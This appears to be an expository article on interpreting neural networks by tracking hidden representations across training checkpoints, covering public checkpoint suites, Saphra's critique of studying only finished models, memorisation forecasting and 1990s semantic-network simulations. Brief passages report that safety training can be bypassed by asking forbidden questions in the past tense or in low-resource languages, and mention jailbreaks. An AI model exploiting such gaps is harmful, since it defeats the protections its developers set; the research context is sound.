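# Interpreting neural networks by following their hidden representations through training

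## What it means to follow a network's representations through training

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large collection of adjustable numbers, called weights, rather than on rules written by a programmer. Training is the automatic process that sets the weights. Interpretability researchers try to work out what a network computes internally. Most of them study the network after training, by running it on chosen inputs and examining its internal activity. Others save copies of the network at many points during training and study how that activity changes from copy to copy. Cognitive scientists did this with small simulated networks in the 1990s, and researchers now do it with language models that have billions of weights.

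### Layers and activation vectors

A network consists of simple units in successive layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function, often one that replaces negative sums with zero. For example, a unit with weights 0.5 and −1 that receives 2 and 0.3 computes the sum 0.5 × 2 − 1 × 0.3 = 0.7. The first layer holds the input, the last gives the output, and the layers in between are called hidden layers.

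For a given input, the values of the units in a hidden layer form a list called the layer's activation vector, or hidden representation, of that input. If the layer has two units, the list has two numbers and can be plotted as a point on a plane. In Amber, a language model with 6.7 billion weights described in *LLM360* (Liu, Qiao et al., 2023), the list has 4,096 numbers. That is too many to plot, but the distance between points is calculated in the same way, and later layers tend to treat inputs similarly when their points are close together.

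### Tokens, loss and training steps

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and is trained to predict the next token. Trott's essay on training dynamics, *How a model got its weights*, uses the example "I like my coffee with cream and", where the next word might be "sugar". The model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. If that token is "sugar", a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. Training reduces the average loss over many predictions.

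The method is gradient descent. For each weight, the training program calculates how steeply the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly, and then moves the weight a small distance the other way:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope

With a weight of 0.50, a slope of 2 and a learning rate of 0.01, the new weight is 0.48. A training step updates all the weights once in this way, using slopes computed from a batch of text. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) presents a set of models built specifically for research on training. Each batch for these models holds 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, so each step uses about 2.1 million tokens.

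An epoch is one complete pass through the training data. Large language models may train for less than one epoch. The standard Pythia models, for example, trained on 300 billion tokens of a 334-billion-token collection. A second set of Pythia models, trained on a version of the collection without near-duplicate documents, made about one and a half passes through its 207 billion tokens. A seed is the number that initializes the random-number generator, which determines the starting weights and sometimes the order of the data. Two runs that differ only in seed finish with different weights, though their representations may still be similar.

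### Transformers, attention and in-context learning

Most current language models are transformers, which turn each token into a vector and pass the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an adjustment to each vector and adds it to that vector. The running total at a layer's output is called the residual stream, and researchers often record activity there.

Attention heads are the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. For each token, a head divides a fixed amount of attention among the tokens in view and mixes in information from each in proportion to its share. In "She liked the marinated lamb", one head might direct most of the attention for "lamb" to "marinated", which indicates that "lamb" means the meat. Amber has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers.

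In-context learning is the ability to pick up a task from the prompt while the weights stay fixed. If a prompt lists "run, running" and "write, writing" and then "jump", a model with this ability continues with "jumping". The model acquires this ability through gradient descent during training.

### The checkpoint procedure

A checkpoint is a saved copy of all the network's weights at one moment of training. To follow a representation, researchers save checkpoints throughout training, feed each one the same inputs, record the activation vectors at a chosen layer, and compare them across checkpoints. A representation's trajectory is the path that it, or some measurement of it, takes from checkpoint to checkpoint.

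As an example with invented numbers, suppose a researcher feeds three items, a sparrow, a trout and a birch, to a small network with a two-unit hidden layer at each of three checkpoints.

| | Start of training | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparrow | (0.2, 0.1) | (1.0, 0.2) | (1.2, 1.0) |
| Trout | (0.1, 0.3) | (1.0, 0.4) | (1.2, −0.8) |
| Birch | (0.3, 0.2) | (−1.0, 0.3) | (−1.3, 0.1) |
| Distance, sparrow to trout | 0.22 | 0.20 | 1.80 |
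| Distance, sparrow to birch | 0.14 | 2.00 | 2.66 |
| Distance, trout to birch | 0.22 | 2.00 | 2.66 |

The distances are straight-line distances, so the distance between sparrow and birch at the end of training is the square root of 2.5² + 0.9². At the start the weights are random, so the arrangement is too, and the sparrow happens to lie nearest the birch. By the middle of training the birch has moved far from both animals, but the sparrow and the trout are still very close together. The two animals separate later. The last column alone shows that the network distinguishes all three items and places the animals closer to each other than to the tree, but it doesn't show that the network separated the tree from the animals first.

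Distances between representations are safer to compare across checkpoints than their raw coordinates, because rotating the whole arrangement would change the coordinates but not the distances.

In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) applied the same steps to a real model. They searched 17 checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B, an open model with about seven billion weights, for directions in its activity that go with character traits such as malice or flattery. At each checkpoint, the model continued the same prompts in two versions, one inviting the trait and one discouraging it. They averaged the activity over the generated words for each version and subtracted one average from the other. A usable direction existed by 0.22% of the way through pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from raw text. That early direction had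 a similarity of only about 0.3 to the final one, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, and the similarity rose steadily at later checkpoints.

The method needs a model that can already write coherent text, so 0.22% of training is the latest the direction could have appeared, as Moskvoretskii and colleagues point out. The prompts stayed the same but the generated text changed, so some of the apparent drift may come from changes in the text rather than in how the model represents it.

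### Public sets of checkpoints

Few research groups can afford to train a large model just to study how it learns, so most work of this kind relies on checkpoints published by others. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) released 25 copies of BERT, a Google language model that fills in missing words, each trained from a different seed. They wanted to know which published findings about BERT held for the training recipe and which held only for one particular copy. They also released intermediate checkpoints for five of the runs.

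The Pythia suite is designed for studying models across training time and size. Its eight sizes range from 70 million to 12 billion weights. All were trained on the same data in the same order, and the release includes tools that reconstruct the exact batch used at each step. Each size has only one seed per data set. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) adds nine seeds at each of five small sizes, the largest with 410 million weights, for about 7,000 new checkpoints. Each seed changes both the starting weights and the composition of the batches, so a difference between two runs cannot be attributed to one rather than the other.

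The LLM360 project published its two first models, Amber and CrystalCoder, with all their intermediate checkpoints, training data and logs.

| Public set | Runs with checkpoints | Checkpoints per run | Spacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiBERTs | 5 seeds, one size | 28 | Every 20,000 steps to 200,000, then every 100,000 to 2 million |
| Pythia | 8 sizes, each on two versions of the data | 154 | Step 0; steps 1, 2, 4 and so on to 512; then every 1,000 to 143,000 |
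| PolyPythias | 10 seeds at each of 5 sizes, counting the originals | 154 | As Pythia |
| LLM360: Amber | 1 | 360 | About every 3.5 billion tokens |
| LLM360: CrystalCoder | 1 | 143 | Spread over 1.4 trillion tokens |

OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, is the main recent addition. The first training stage of the 7-billion-weight OLMo 2 ends at 3,896 billion tokens, and *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses 25 checkpoints from it, the earliest at 5 billion. *How2Everything* (2026) lists checkpoints for the same model from step 9,000 to step 928,646, and others for the versions with 1 and 32 billion weights. Moskvoretskii and colleagues report that OLMo 3 7B has a checkpoint roughly every 4 billion tokens. They also used Apertus, a multilingual model of similar size with a checkpoint every 210 billion tokens.

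Entrants in the BabyLM competition train models on about as much text as a child encounters. In *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) require entrants to submit checkpoints every million words up to 10 million, every 10 million up to 100 million and, in the larger tracks, every 100 million up to a billion, partly to compare the models' progress with that of children.

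### What falls between two checkpoints

The spacing between checkpoints limits how precisely a researcher can date a change. After step 512, Pythia's next checkpoints are at steps 1,000 and 2,000, or about 2.1 and 4.2 billion tokens. Suppose that an attention head takes on a new function at step 1,200. The function is absent from the checkpoint at step 1,000 and complete in the one at step 2,000, so a researcher can report only that the change came after step 1,000 and no later than step 2,000. A jump within ten steps and a gradual climb over the whole interval would produce the same two measurements. If a second head changed at step 1,900, the researcher could not tell which head changed first, or whether one change led to the other.

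The gap in the checkpoint schedule is awkward because Van der Wal and colleagues find that the Pythia models begin to give non-random answers to test questions around step 1,000. They also cite earlier work that found certain attention heads and in-context learning appearing together at about 2.5 billion tokens, which is close to step 1,200. To save computation, they tested accuracy at fewer steps than the schedule includes: 1,000, 3,000 and then every 10,000 steps. Any claim about what happens to accuracy between steps 3,000 and 13,000 therefore relies on measurements at only those two steps.

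Widening the intervals between checkpoints is a sensible compromise, since the fastest changes tend to come early, but a schedule that starts late misses those changes. Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition*, found that Pythia models begin to prefer correct word endings by about 100 million tokens, near step 48, between the checkpoints at steps 32 and 64. They could not look for the same turning point in OLMo 3, which has no public checkpoints that early. Amber's checkpoints also miss its first 3.5 billion tokens of training, and Pythia's entire run would fit inside two of Apertus's checkpoint intervals.

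If the data order and the optimiser's state are public, a researcher with enough computing power can restart training from the checkpoint before a gap and save checkpoints more often. This is one practical reason the LLM360 release includes the optimiser states along with the weights.

### Why the frontier models stay closed

Outsiders cannot follow representations through training in models such as GPT-4 or Claude, because the developers publish neither the intermediate weights nor the final ones. Outsiders can see the text these models produce but not their activation vectors. The intermediate checkpoints almost certainly exist, since developers routinely save them to recover from hardware faults.

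Even among models whose final weights are public, checkpoints became rarer as the models improved. Liu and colleagues compared 14 earlier releases with their own two and found that GPT-J, BLOOM and Pythia came with intermediate checkpoints, while LLaMA, Falcon, Llama 2, Qwen, Mistral and Yi did not. *LLM360* notes that detailed training logs stay with the groups that do the training. *Crystal* (2024), a later paper from the same project, links the secrecy to cost, because training takes so much capital that few organisations do it, and much of what they learn stays private. Both accounts come from people who campaign for open release, not from the laboratories, and commercial advantage is another obvious motive. Some fully open models are fairly large. K2 Diamond, also from LLM360, has 65 billion weights, and *LLM360 K2* (2025) presents it as the first fully open model at that scale. Applying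 patterns found in such models to the strongest systems is still an extrapolation.

### Order, disappearance and dependence

A trajectory can indicate the order in which structures appear. Shirin Abkenar and colleagues compared the probabilities of a correct and an incorrect word ending at each checkpoint, such as "books." and "book." after "I love". In Pythia, the preference for the correct ending levelled off between 1 and 10 billion training tokens, while the models' internal vectors for the same words took more than 100 billion to settle near their final directions. In OLMo 3, both plateaus came later, at 10 to 100 billion tokens and at 2 trillion, but in the same order. However, the first measurement is a probability and the second is a distance from the finished state, so the conclusion that models learn word endings before meanings depends partly on what counts as mature for each.

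Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, avoided that difficulty by setting the same accuracy threshold for all 91 of their tasks and recording the first checkpoint at which a model passed it. The models learned the tasks in much the same order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 across OLMo, LLM360 and Pythia models. They mostly learned tasks that chain two operations, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING", after the individual operations. The agreement between models disappeared when the threshold was instead a fraction of each model's own best score.

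Some structures appear during training and then fade, and the finished network may hold no trace of them. Trott describes work by Tyler Chang and colleagues, who compared the predictions of small transformers with simple tables of token counts. Early in training, the predictions resembled those based only on how common each token is. This similarity peaked around step 1,000, after which the predictions came to resemble those from tables of two-token sequences, then three, four and five.

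Features left over from early training can also mislead an analyst. Some neurons in image networks respond to a single category of picture, and they once seemed a promising way to understand how such networks work. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, recount later findings that these neurons made performance worse and were a remnant of early training. An analyst with only the final weights would have found them easily and drawn the wrong conclusion about their use.

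Showing that one thing depends on another is harder than showing which came first, because one can precede the other without contributing to it. Trott and a co-author followed attention heads that link an ambiguous word like "lamb" to the word that clarifies it, and found that the heads' attention rose along with the model's ability to tell the senses apart. To test for dependence, they also disabled the heads at every checkpoint (ablation). Performance dropped only at checkpoints where the model already had the ability. The drop was smaller in larger models, because other heads performed some of the same function.

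Ablation of this kind shows that a behaviour relies on a component at a given checkpoint, but not whether the component had to form before the behaviour could develop. Testing that requires changing the course of training. Biderman and colleagues cite such an experiment on language models that quite suddenly develop an internal representation of sentence structure, shortly before their grammar improves. The experimenters changed when that representation formed and confirmed that its formation caused the improvement in grammar.

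## The argument that the finished network is not enough

Naomi Saphra coined the term "interpretability creationism" for the habit of studying networks only once training has ended. She argued against this habit in a 2023 essay of the same name for the online magazine The Gradient, while she was a postdoctoral researcher at New York University. She compares it to natural history before Darwin. Cuckoos lay their eggs in other birds' nests, and for centuries Europeans believed that the nesting bird was honoured by the egg and fed the chick out of hospitality. Anyone who considers how the cuckoo's habit evolved can see that the cuckoo is exploiting the other bird. Saphra thinks researchers who look only at a trained network are liable to make the same kind of mistake.

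### Why a tidy pattern can mislead

An orderly pattern in a network doesn't by itself show that the network uses the pattern, but researchers who find one tend to propose a purpose that fits it. For example, if an attention head's attention follows the grammar of a sentence, the head looks like the part of the network that handles grammar.

Saphra borrows several other possibilities from evolutionary biology. The structure could be a leftover, like the human tailbone, that did something early in training and no longer does. It could be a side effect of training, like junk DNA, which makes up most of the genome without affecting the body. Competition could have shaped it, as when an animal with a keen sense of smell relies less on its eyes and comes to see less sharply. Or it could depend on something that developed earlier, as a complex eye depends on a simpler sensitivity to light. She expects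 leftovers because networks behave so differently early and late in training. The usual example of a leftover is the class-selective neurons of image networks.

One of her examples concerns grammar. Some researchers hold that language models represent a sentence as a tree of nested phrases, because words that are close on the tree also have similar hidden representations. Saphra points out that such words also tend to occur together. In "My uncle drove me to a football match", "football" and "match" belong to the same phrase, but they are also a common pair, and their frequent pairing alone could explain why their representations are similar. Measurements on the finished model fit both accounts. She is more confident in the tree account for some models because they learn links between nearby words first, and learn longer links more easily when they can build them from short, familiar phrases.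 This favours the tree account but doesn't prove that a finished model uses trees.

Saphra has several objections to relying on experiments that switch the structure off to see what happens. Such an experiment may test only one kind of behaviour, and a small edit to a few units can miss how those units interact with the rest. The edit also puts the network in a state that never occurred in training, where it may behave erratically whether or not the edited part matters. In a 2025 interview, Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, she gave the example of a model that gets worse at French when a researcher shuts off one neuron. The neuron might handle French, or it might interact strongly with many other parts, so that shutting it off harms the model in many ways.

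### The text classifiers that fell into clusters

Saphra's main example comes from a study she co-wrote, *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022). It examined copies of BERT after fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower task. One such task, MNLI, is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. McCoy, Min and Linzen had already fine-tuned 100 copies on MNLI for *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), changing only the random seed. The copies did about equally well on the ordinary test. In one kind of trick question, the second sentence reuses the words of the first but doesn't follow from it, as with "The judge saw the athlete" and "The athlete saw the judge". A model that only checks for shared words gets these wrong. The copies' accuracy on them ranged from 5% to 55%, where guessing would give 50%.

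Juneja and colleagues looked for the source of the difference by blending pairs of models:

blended weights = α × weights of model A + (1 − α) × weights of model B

They moved α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and measured the loss of each blend. For example, with invented numbers, if both models have a loss of 0.40 and the halfway blend has a loss of 0.55, a barrier of 0.15 separates them. If the loss never rises along the line, the two models lie in the same basin, a region of low loss. The researchers took the highest barrier on any stretch of the line as the distance between two models and grouped the models by distance.

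The 100 MNLI models formed two clusters, one of 88 and one of 12. The larger cluster averaged 30% accuracy on the trick questions and the smaller averaged 10%, but on the ordinary test they averaged 84.4% and 83.9%.

The final weights fit two explanations. The seed may have sent each run into one basin or the other, where it stayed. Or every run may pass through the poor basin on its way to the better one, and the 12 models were simply slow, in which case the only finding would be that some runs take longer than others. Only in the second case should the 12 models leave the smaller cluster as training goes on.

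To check, Juneja and colleagues measured the distances at three stages of fine-tuning. Some models near the edge of the poorer cluster drifted towards the better one, but models near the centre of either cluster moved closer to that centre, which is the opposite of what slow runs would do.

The result is narrower than the essay suggests. The researchers ran the checkpoint test on a different task, in which models judge whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. There the two clusters differed much less in behaviour, scoring 0.436 and 0.424 on the questions with scrambled word order. All three stages also came from a three-epoch run, so a much longer run might still free the trapped models. RoBERTa, a relative of BERT with longer pretraining, showed no clear clusters, and on a third task only one model in 48 stood apart.

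Saphra says repeating an analysis at several checkpoints adds very little work. That is true of a single measurement on a single model, but in this study each round of comparisons among 100 models took 114 hours of GPU time, compared with about 500 hours to fine-tune the Quora models.

### Origin and present function

The test scores already showed that the finished models handled trick questions differently. The researchers learned from the checkpoints why the runs had turned out differently.

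A component's function is what it contributes to the network's output now, and the output depends only on the input and the current weights. If an engineer typed a trained network's weights into another network, the two would behave identically, and each component would do the same thing in both. So a component's history can be evidence about its function, but it can't settle what that function is. The evidence can also mislead, because a component's function can change during training. Induction heads are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict what followed it. They form as in-context learning improves, but Biderman and colleagues cite later work in which language models rely on them less as they store each task in their weights.

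Researchers can therefore answer many questions about function using only the finished network. They can ablate a component, or replace its activity with activity recorded on another input, and measure what changes. Saphra is right that such edits can push a network into unfamiliar states, but ablating a component at ten checkpoints creates the same problem at each one. A better remedy is to use replacement values that the network produces on ordinary text.

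When a structure appears during training is evidence that a single ablation can't provide. Saphra told Quanta Magazine that if a structure is responsible for an ability, the two should arise together. She also recommends training many copies of a network from different seeds and checking whether those with a given structure also share a behaviour. That is good evidence of a link, but it requires many finished networks rather than many checkpoints of one network.

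Saphra concedes much of this in her essay. She writes that watching training can't answer every question and that causal claims need interventions. Even claims that already rest on training observations may need experiments, just as biologists who study antibiotic resistance have to expose bacteria to antibiotics. She also accepts that some claims need no history, such as that certain neurons respond to a certain property. Her examples of organs with an obvious purpose are eyes, hearts and, as a joke about an ancient theory, brains, which she says are refrigerators. The ancient theory supports her argument because it misread a finished organ. But it also counts against her, because physiologists corrected it by experimenting on animals and observing injured patients, not by tracing how the brain evolved.

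Trott makes a more modest case for studying training history. He doubts that any procedure will settle what a language model is doing, and he wants researchers to back each claim with several kinds of evidence, including training history. His study of words like "lamb" illustrates this. The timing of the heads' attention suggested that they played a role, and ablation confirmed it, but neither showed what the heads were computing. To find out, he and his co-author changed the clarifying word's position and part of speech, a test that would work just as well on a finished model. The heads in smaller models performed poorly after these changes, which suggests that they did something as simple as attending to the previous word. The heads in larger models performed better and may respond more generally to words that modify a noun.

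### Predict, intervene, design

In a 2026 position paper, Biderman and colleagues, including Saphra, go further than Saphra's essay. They argue that a science of AI should explain the training process, and they treat a finished model as one snapshot of it. They object to developers correcting faults after training instead of asking why they arose. For example, when the image generator DALL-E 2 drew mostly white men for prompts such as "CEO", OpenAI secretly added words like "Black" or "female" to users' prompts, which left the model's bias unchanged.

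Biderman and colleagues propose measuring progress by three abilities, each harder than the last. Prediction means forecasting a property of a model before its training run ends, and ideally before it starts. Developers can already predict the final loss with scaling laws, which are curves that relate it to a model's size and computing budget. Intervention means noticing that a run is going wrong and correcting it, for instance by changing the data when a model starts to memorise private text. Design means choosing a property in advance and building a training procedure that reliably produces it. Nobody can yet do that even for a fairly simple target, such as an image generator that shows women in each profession as often as US labour statistics record them. Matching the share of women in the training images to those statistics isn't enough.

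The paper adds that these abilities are signs of understanding rather than proof of it. A curve fitted to past training runs can predict well without explaining anything.

Some forecasts use hidden representations, though others, such as scaling laws, do not. Saphra cites Lovering and colleagues, who measured how easily they could extract a feature from a model before fine-tuning. Combined with an analysis of the fine-tuning data, this measurement was more informative about the tuned model's performance than a probe applied after fine-tuning.

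### Forecasting what a model will memorise

To support the case for trajectories, the position paper states that intermediate checkpoints predict a model's final memorisation better than smaller finished models do. It cites *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues, 2023), but that paper's corrected results don't support this claim.

In the 2023 study, a training sequence counts as memorised if the model, given its first 32 tokens, reproduces the next 32 exactly. Its scenario is that an engineer wants to know, before paying for a full run, whether the model will memorise certain sensitive texts, and uses a cheaper model to predict this. Precision is the share of sequences memorised by the cheaper model that the full model also memorises. Recall is the share of sequences memorised by the full model that the cheaper model also memorised.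 The engineer cares most about recall, because the expensive model may leak a sequence the prediction missed, while a false alarm wastes only the cost of the cheaper model.

The table compares forecasts for the 12-billion-weight Pythia model. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the number of tokens, so the cost column follows from the models' sizes and the share of training completed.

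| Forecast from | Share of full training cost | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished model, 1.4 billion weights | 12% | 0.926 | 0.554 |
| 12-billion model after 23 million sequences | 16% | 0.918 | 0.500 |
| Finished model, 2.8 billion weights | 23% | 0.909 | 0.658 |
| 12-billion model after 44 million sequences | 30% | 0.915 | 0.575 |
| Finished model, 6.9 billion weights | 58% | 0.884 | 0.795 |
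| 12-billion model after 85 million sequences | 58% | 0.911 | 0.711 |

For similar compute, the finished smaller model has the higher recall each time. The rows may not be strictly comparable, because the checkpoint tests cover only the first 23 million sequences, but the study's own comparison at equal compute is consistent with them. Below about 1% of the full compute budget, a larger model stopped early was the better predictor. Between 1% and 10%, size made no difference, and above 10% the smallest model trained for that budget was best. Biderman and colleagues concluded that small models were not viable predictors and that checkpoints were similarly ineffective after accounting for compute.

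They also report that a coding error inflated the recall figures for checkpoints in an earlier draft, and the 2026 claim may come from that draft. A later passage in the position paper itself calls forecasting specific memorised sequences an open problem.

More recent work is more encouraging. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) compared two groups of memorised sequences with control sequences during Pythia's training. The loss on one group diverged from the loss on the controls by step 256 and on the other by step 1,000, both less than 1% of the way through. By step 10,000, the model could reproduce more than 80% of the memorised material when scored token by token, almost double the figure for the controls. A test that requires all 32 tokens to be correct misses much of this early learning. But the engineer needs a forecast for a particular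 sequence, which a gap between group averages does not yet provide.

Fine-tuning may be an easier case. According to *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning* (2025), partial memorisation rises sharply in the early epochs for samples that the model later memorises in full, so developers can act in time. The signal was less consistent in a model with 1.4 billion weights, where partial memorisation fell for samples that the model memorised in later epochs.

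The order of the training data complicates forecasts of what a model will memorise. The 2023 study suggested putting sensitive texts early in training, so that engineers could use an early checkpoint to see whether the model memorises them. That advice relied on a finding that a text's position made no difference to memorisation. The position paper reports that later work with better methods found that models are more likely to memorise data that appears later in training. If so, moving a text to the front would make the model less likely to memorise it, changing the outcome the engineer is trying to forecast.

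### Rival views and the replies

Biderman and colleagues answer several objections to their programme, including one that engineering is enough as long as large experiments, benchmarks and later fixes keep improving the systems. They reply that such fixes are fragile. Safety training can fail when a user asks a forbidden question in the past tense or in a language with little training data, and further fine-tuning on harmless text can undo it. These examples show that the fixes can break, but the paper offers little evidence that a theory of training would lead to sturdier ones.

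A second objection is that networks are too complicated, or training too random, for useful theory. The reply is that there are scaling laws and other regularities in what networks learn first, and that genetics and thermodynamics describe random processes statistically. This refutes the claim that no theory is possible, since scaling laws already predict the loss. Memorisation is a weaker example, given the 2023 results. The reply also doesn't address a related worry, described in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, that as systems grow more complex, faithful explanations of them may become too complex to be useful. A scaling law can be accurate without explaining anything about a particular model.

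People who work on safety raise a more practical objection, that companies are deploying models now and can't wait for a theory. Biderman and colleagues agree that short-term measures are often necessary and present the study of training as a supplement, which is sensible and removes most of the disagreement. They also say that recurring failures such as jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's safety training, are a direct result of fixing problems afterwards. By their own standards, this causal claim needs an experiment comparing models trained differently from the start.

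## Simulations of semantic networks in the 1990s

Cognitive scientists were comparing snapshots of networks taken during training almost thirty years before Saphra's essay. Their networks were small enough for one figure to show the activity of every unit in a layer, and they used them to study how children acquire concepts and how patients with brain disease lose them. Most researchers who looked inside such networks did so only after training. Two studies show how much they could learn from trained networks.

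### Reading finished networks

Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, trained a network on two family trees of the same shape, one English and one Italian, with twelve people in each. The network received a person and a relationship, such as Colin and "has aunt", and had to turn on the output units for the right people. Each person had a separate input unit, so the inputs contained no information about anyone's age, nationality or place in the family. The 24 person units fed a layer of only six units, so the network had to represent each person as a pattern of six numbers.

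Hinton printed the weights from the 24 person units to those six units and looked for a rule in each set. One unit separated the English people from the Italians. Another coded generation, with intermediate activity for the middle generation, and a third coded the branch of the family. The training examples did not include these properties. No unit coded a person's sex, probably because the relationship word already fixes the sex of the answer. Hinton trained the network on 100 of the 104 facts in the trees and tested it on the other four. The network got all four right in one run and three in another.

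He also made the final weights easier to read by shrinking each one by 0.2% after every update, a technique known as weight decay, so that a weight stayed large only if it continued to reduce the error. A run without weight decay reached negligible error after 573 passes through the examples, but the printed weights come from 1,500 passes with it. The decay probably also erased anything the network had used early in training and then dropped. The printed weights don't show whether the nationality unit or the generation unit formed first.

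Elman (1991), in *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure*, studied a recurrent network, which reads a sentence one word at a time and combines each word with a copy of its previous hidden activity. He trained it to predict the next word in sentences with nested clauses, such as "boys who Mary chases feed cats". He then froze the weights, ran test sentences through the network and recorded the activity of its 70 hidden units after each word. He plotted these vectors using principal component analysis, which finds perpendicular directions in order of how much the vectors vary along them. Position along the second direction indicated whether the main subject was singular or plural. The paths of the hidden vectors for "boy who boys chase chases boy" and "boys who boys chase chase boy" stayed apart through the words "who boys chase" and merged at the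 main verb, after which the subject's number was no longer needed for prediction.

Elman called these paths trajectories, but they run from word to word while the weights stay fixed. They can't explain one of his findings about training. The network failed when he gave it the full mix of sentences from the start, but succeeded when he began with simple sentences and then raised the share of complex ones to 25%, 50% and 75%. He thought the early phase usefully constrained later learning. Recording hidden activity after each phase could have shown what the network had learned in the early phase, but he analysed the network only after the fourth.

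### Snapshots of one network

McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995) changed the method in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, which proposed that the brain has a fast learning system that stores individual events and a slow one that gradually extracts the structure shared by many experiences. To illustrate slow learning, they retrained a network that the psychologist David Rumelhart had published in 1990.

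Rumelhart had taken his facts from a semantic network, a kind of diagram that psychologists used in the 1960s and 1970s to model how people store knowledge. Links marked "isa" connect each concept to a more general one, so "canary" is linked to "bird", "bird" to "animal", and "animal" to "living thing". The diagram records each fact once, at the most general concept for which it is true, so "has feathers" is attached to "bird" and canaries inherit it. Rumelhart wanted a neural network to acquire the same knowledge without a built-in hierarchy.

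His network has eight input units for items (pine, oak, rose, daisy, robin, canary, sunfish and salmon) and four for relations (isa, is, can and has). The item units feed a layer of eight representation units. These and the relation units feed a second hidden layer, which feeds 36 output units, one for each possible completion. For the input "robin can", the correct outputs are "grow", "move" and "fly". The inputs for robin and canary are no more alike than the inputs for robin and oak, so any similarity between the patterns for robin and canary on the representation units has to come from training.

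McClelland and his co-authors trained this network for 500 epochs. At epochs 25, 200 and 500 they activated each item's input unit in turn and recorded the activations of the eight representation units. At epoch 25 the similarities between items were essentially random, and oak was closer to canary than to pine. By epoch 200 the plants had separated from the animals, but the finer groups hadn't formed, and pine was still closer to daisy than to oak. At epoch 500 the whole hierarchy was present. The two trees were most alike, as were the two flowers, the two birds and the two fish. The trees were closer to the flowers than to the animals, and the birds were closer to the fish than to the plants.

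From this sequence they inferred that the network moves from coarse distinctions to finer ones, which they called progressive differentiation. They compared it with the psychologist Frank Keil's work in the 1970s, in which he asked children whether sentences such as "This chair is an hour long" were silly or OK. Kindergarten children made only two or three distinctions between kinds of thing, and older children made more. Rogers and McClelland (2003), in *Semantic Cognition*, recall that Rumelhart's original model had differentiated in the same way, but that Rumelhart was interested in it as an alternative to symbolic models of knowledge. McClelland connected it with child development.

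The network's results only loosely resemble Keil's. The children he studied sorted events, objects and people by what one can sensibly say about them, while the network sorted plants and animals by their properties. The trees of distinctions that McClelland and colleagues reprint also come from individual children in different school grades, not from one child over several years.

### The replication

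Rogers and McClelland repeated the simulation with the same network and the same facts. Each epoch presented all 32 pairs of item and relation once, in a new random order, and the program updated the weights after every pair. Training lasted 3,500 epochs, and by the end every output was within 0.1 of its correct value of 0 or 1. They recorded the activations of the representation units for all eight items at epochs 50, 100 and 150.

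At epoch 50 the eight patterns were nearly the same, with most activations around 0.5. By epoch 100 the plants resembled one another and differed from the animals, but oak was closer to rose than to pine. By epoch 150 each item had its own pattern, and the similarities between patterns matched the hierarchy.

| Grouping of the items | 1995 simulation | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| No meaningful groups | Epoch 25 | Epoch 50 |
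| Plants apart from animals, finer groups still wrong | Epoch 200 | Epoch 100 |
| Whole hierarchy | Epoch 500 | Epoch 150 |

Changes occurred in the same order in both simulations, but at different epochs. The simulations used different starting weights, target values and other settings, so their epoch numbers are not directly comparable. Each has only three snapshots, so neither shows precisely when a change occurred.

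### From distances to trees and paths

Both studies presented the similarities as cluster trees. To build one, a program finds the two items whose representations are closest, joins them, and treats the pair as a single item. It repeats this until all the items are in one group. The height at which two branches join is the distance between them.

In the earlier invented example, the sparrow and the trout are 0.20 apart at the middle checkpoint, so they join first, at a height of 0.20. If the program replaces the pair with its average, (1.0, 0.3), the birch joins at a height of 2.00. At the start of training, the sparrow and the birch happen to be closest, so they join at 0.14 and the trout joins them at 0.21.

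Hierarchical clustering produces a tree even when the positions are random, so the heights at which branches join matter as much as the groups. Rogers and McClelland's tree for epoch 50 is almost flat, and they treat its grouping as meaningless. A tree also reduces all the distances between two groups to one height, and the left-to-right order of its branches means nothing. Elman had already objected that cluster diagrams give only an indirect picture of the representations and play down movement from one state to another.

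Rogers and McClelland used multidimensional scaling to show how the representations moved during training. They took the representations of the eight items at ten equally spaced points in the first 1,500 epochs, which gave 80 vectors of eight numbers each, and calculated the distance between every pair of vectors. A program then placed 80 dots on a plane so that the distances between dots matched the original distances as closely as possible. A line through each item's ten dots traces its trajectory. Dots from early and late in training are comparable because all ten time points went into a single calculation, whereas ten separate plots could each have come out rotated or flipped.

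In the plot, the items begin bunched in the middle and divide into plants and animals. Each group then splits in two, and finally the members of each pair move apart. The paths are not straight. The canary, for example, first moves with all the animals, then with the robin, and later separates from it.

A flat plot of points from an eight-dimensional space usually distorts some of the distances between them. In three dimensions, for example, four points can all be equally far apart, at the corners of a regular tetrahedron, but no arrangement on a plane allows this. If the program puts the points at the corners of a square, two of the six distances come out about 40% longer than the rest, and a reader may see a difference that doesn't exist. Two paths can also meet on the plane while the representations remain far apart in the original space. Rogers and McClelland also plotted the distances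 between groups directly, and that plot is more reliable when the two seem to disagree.

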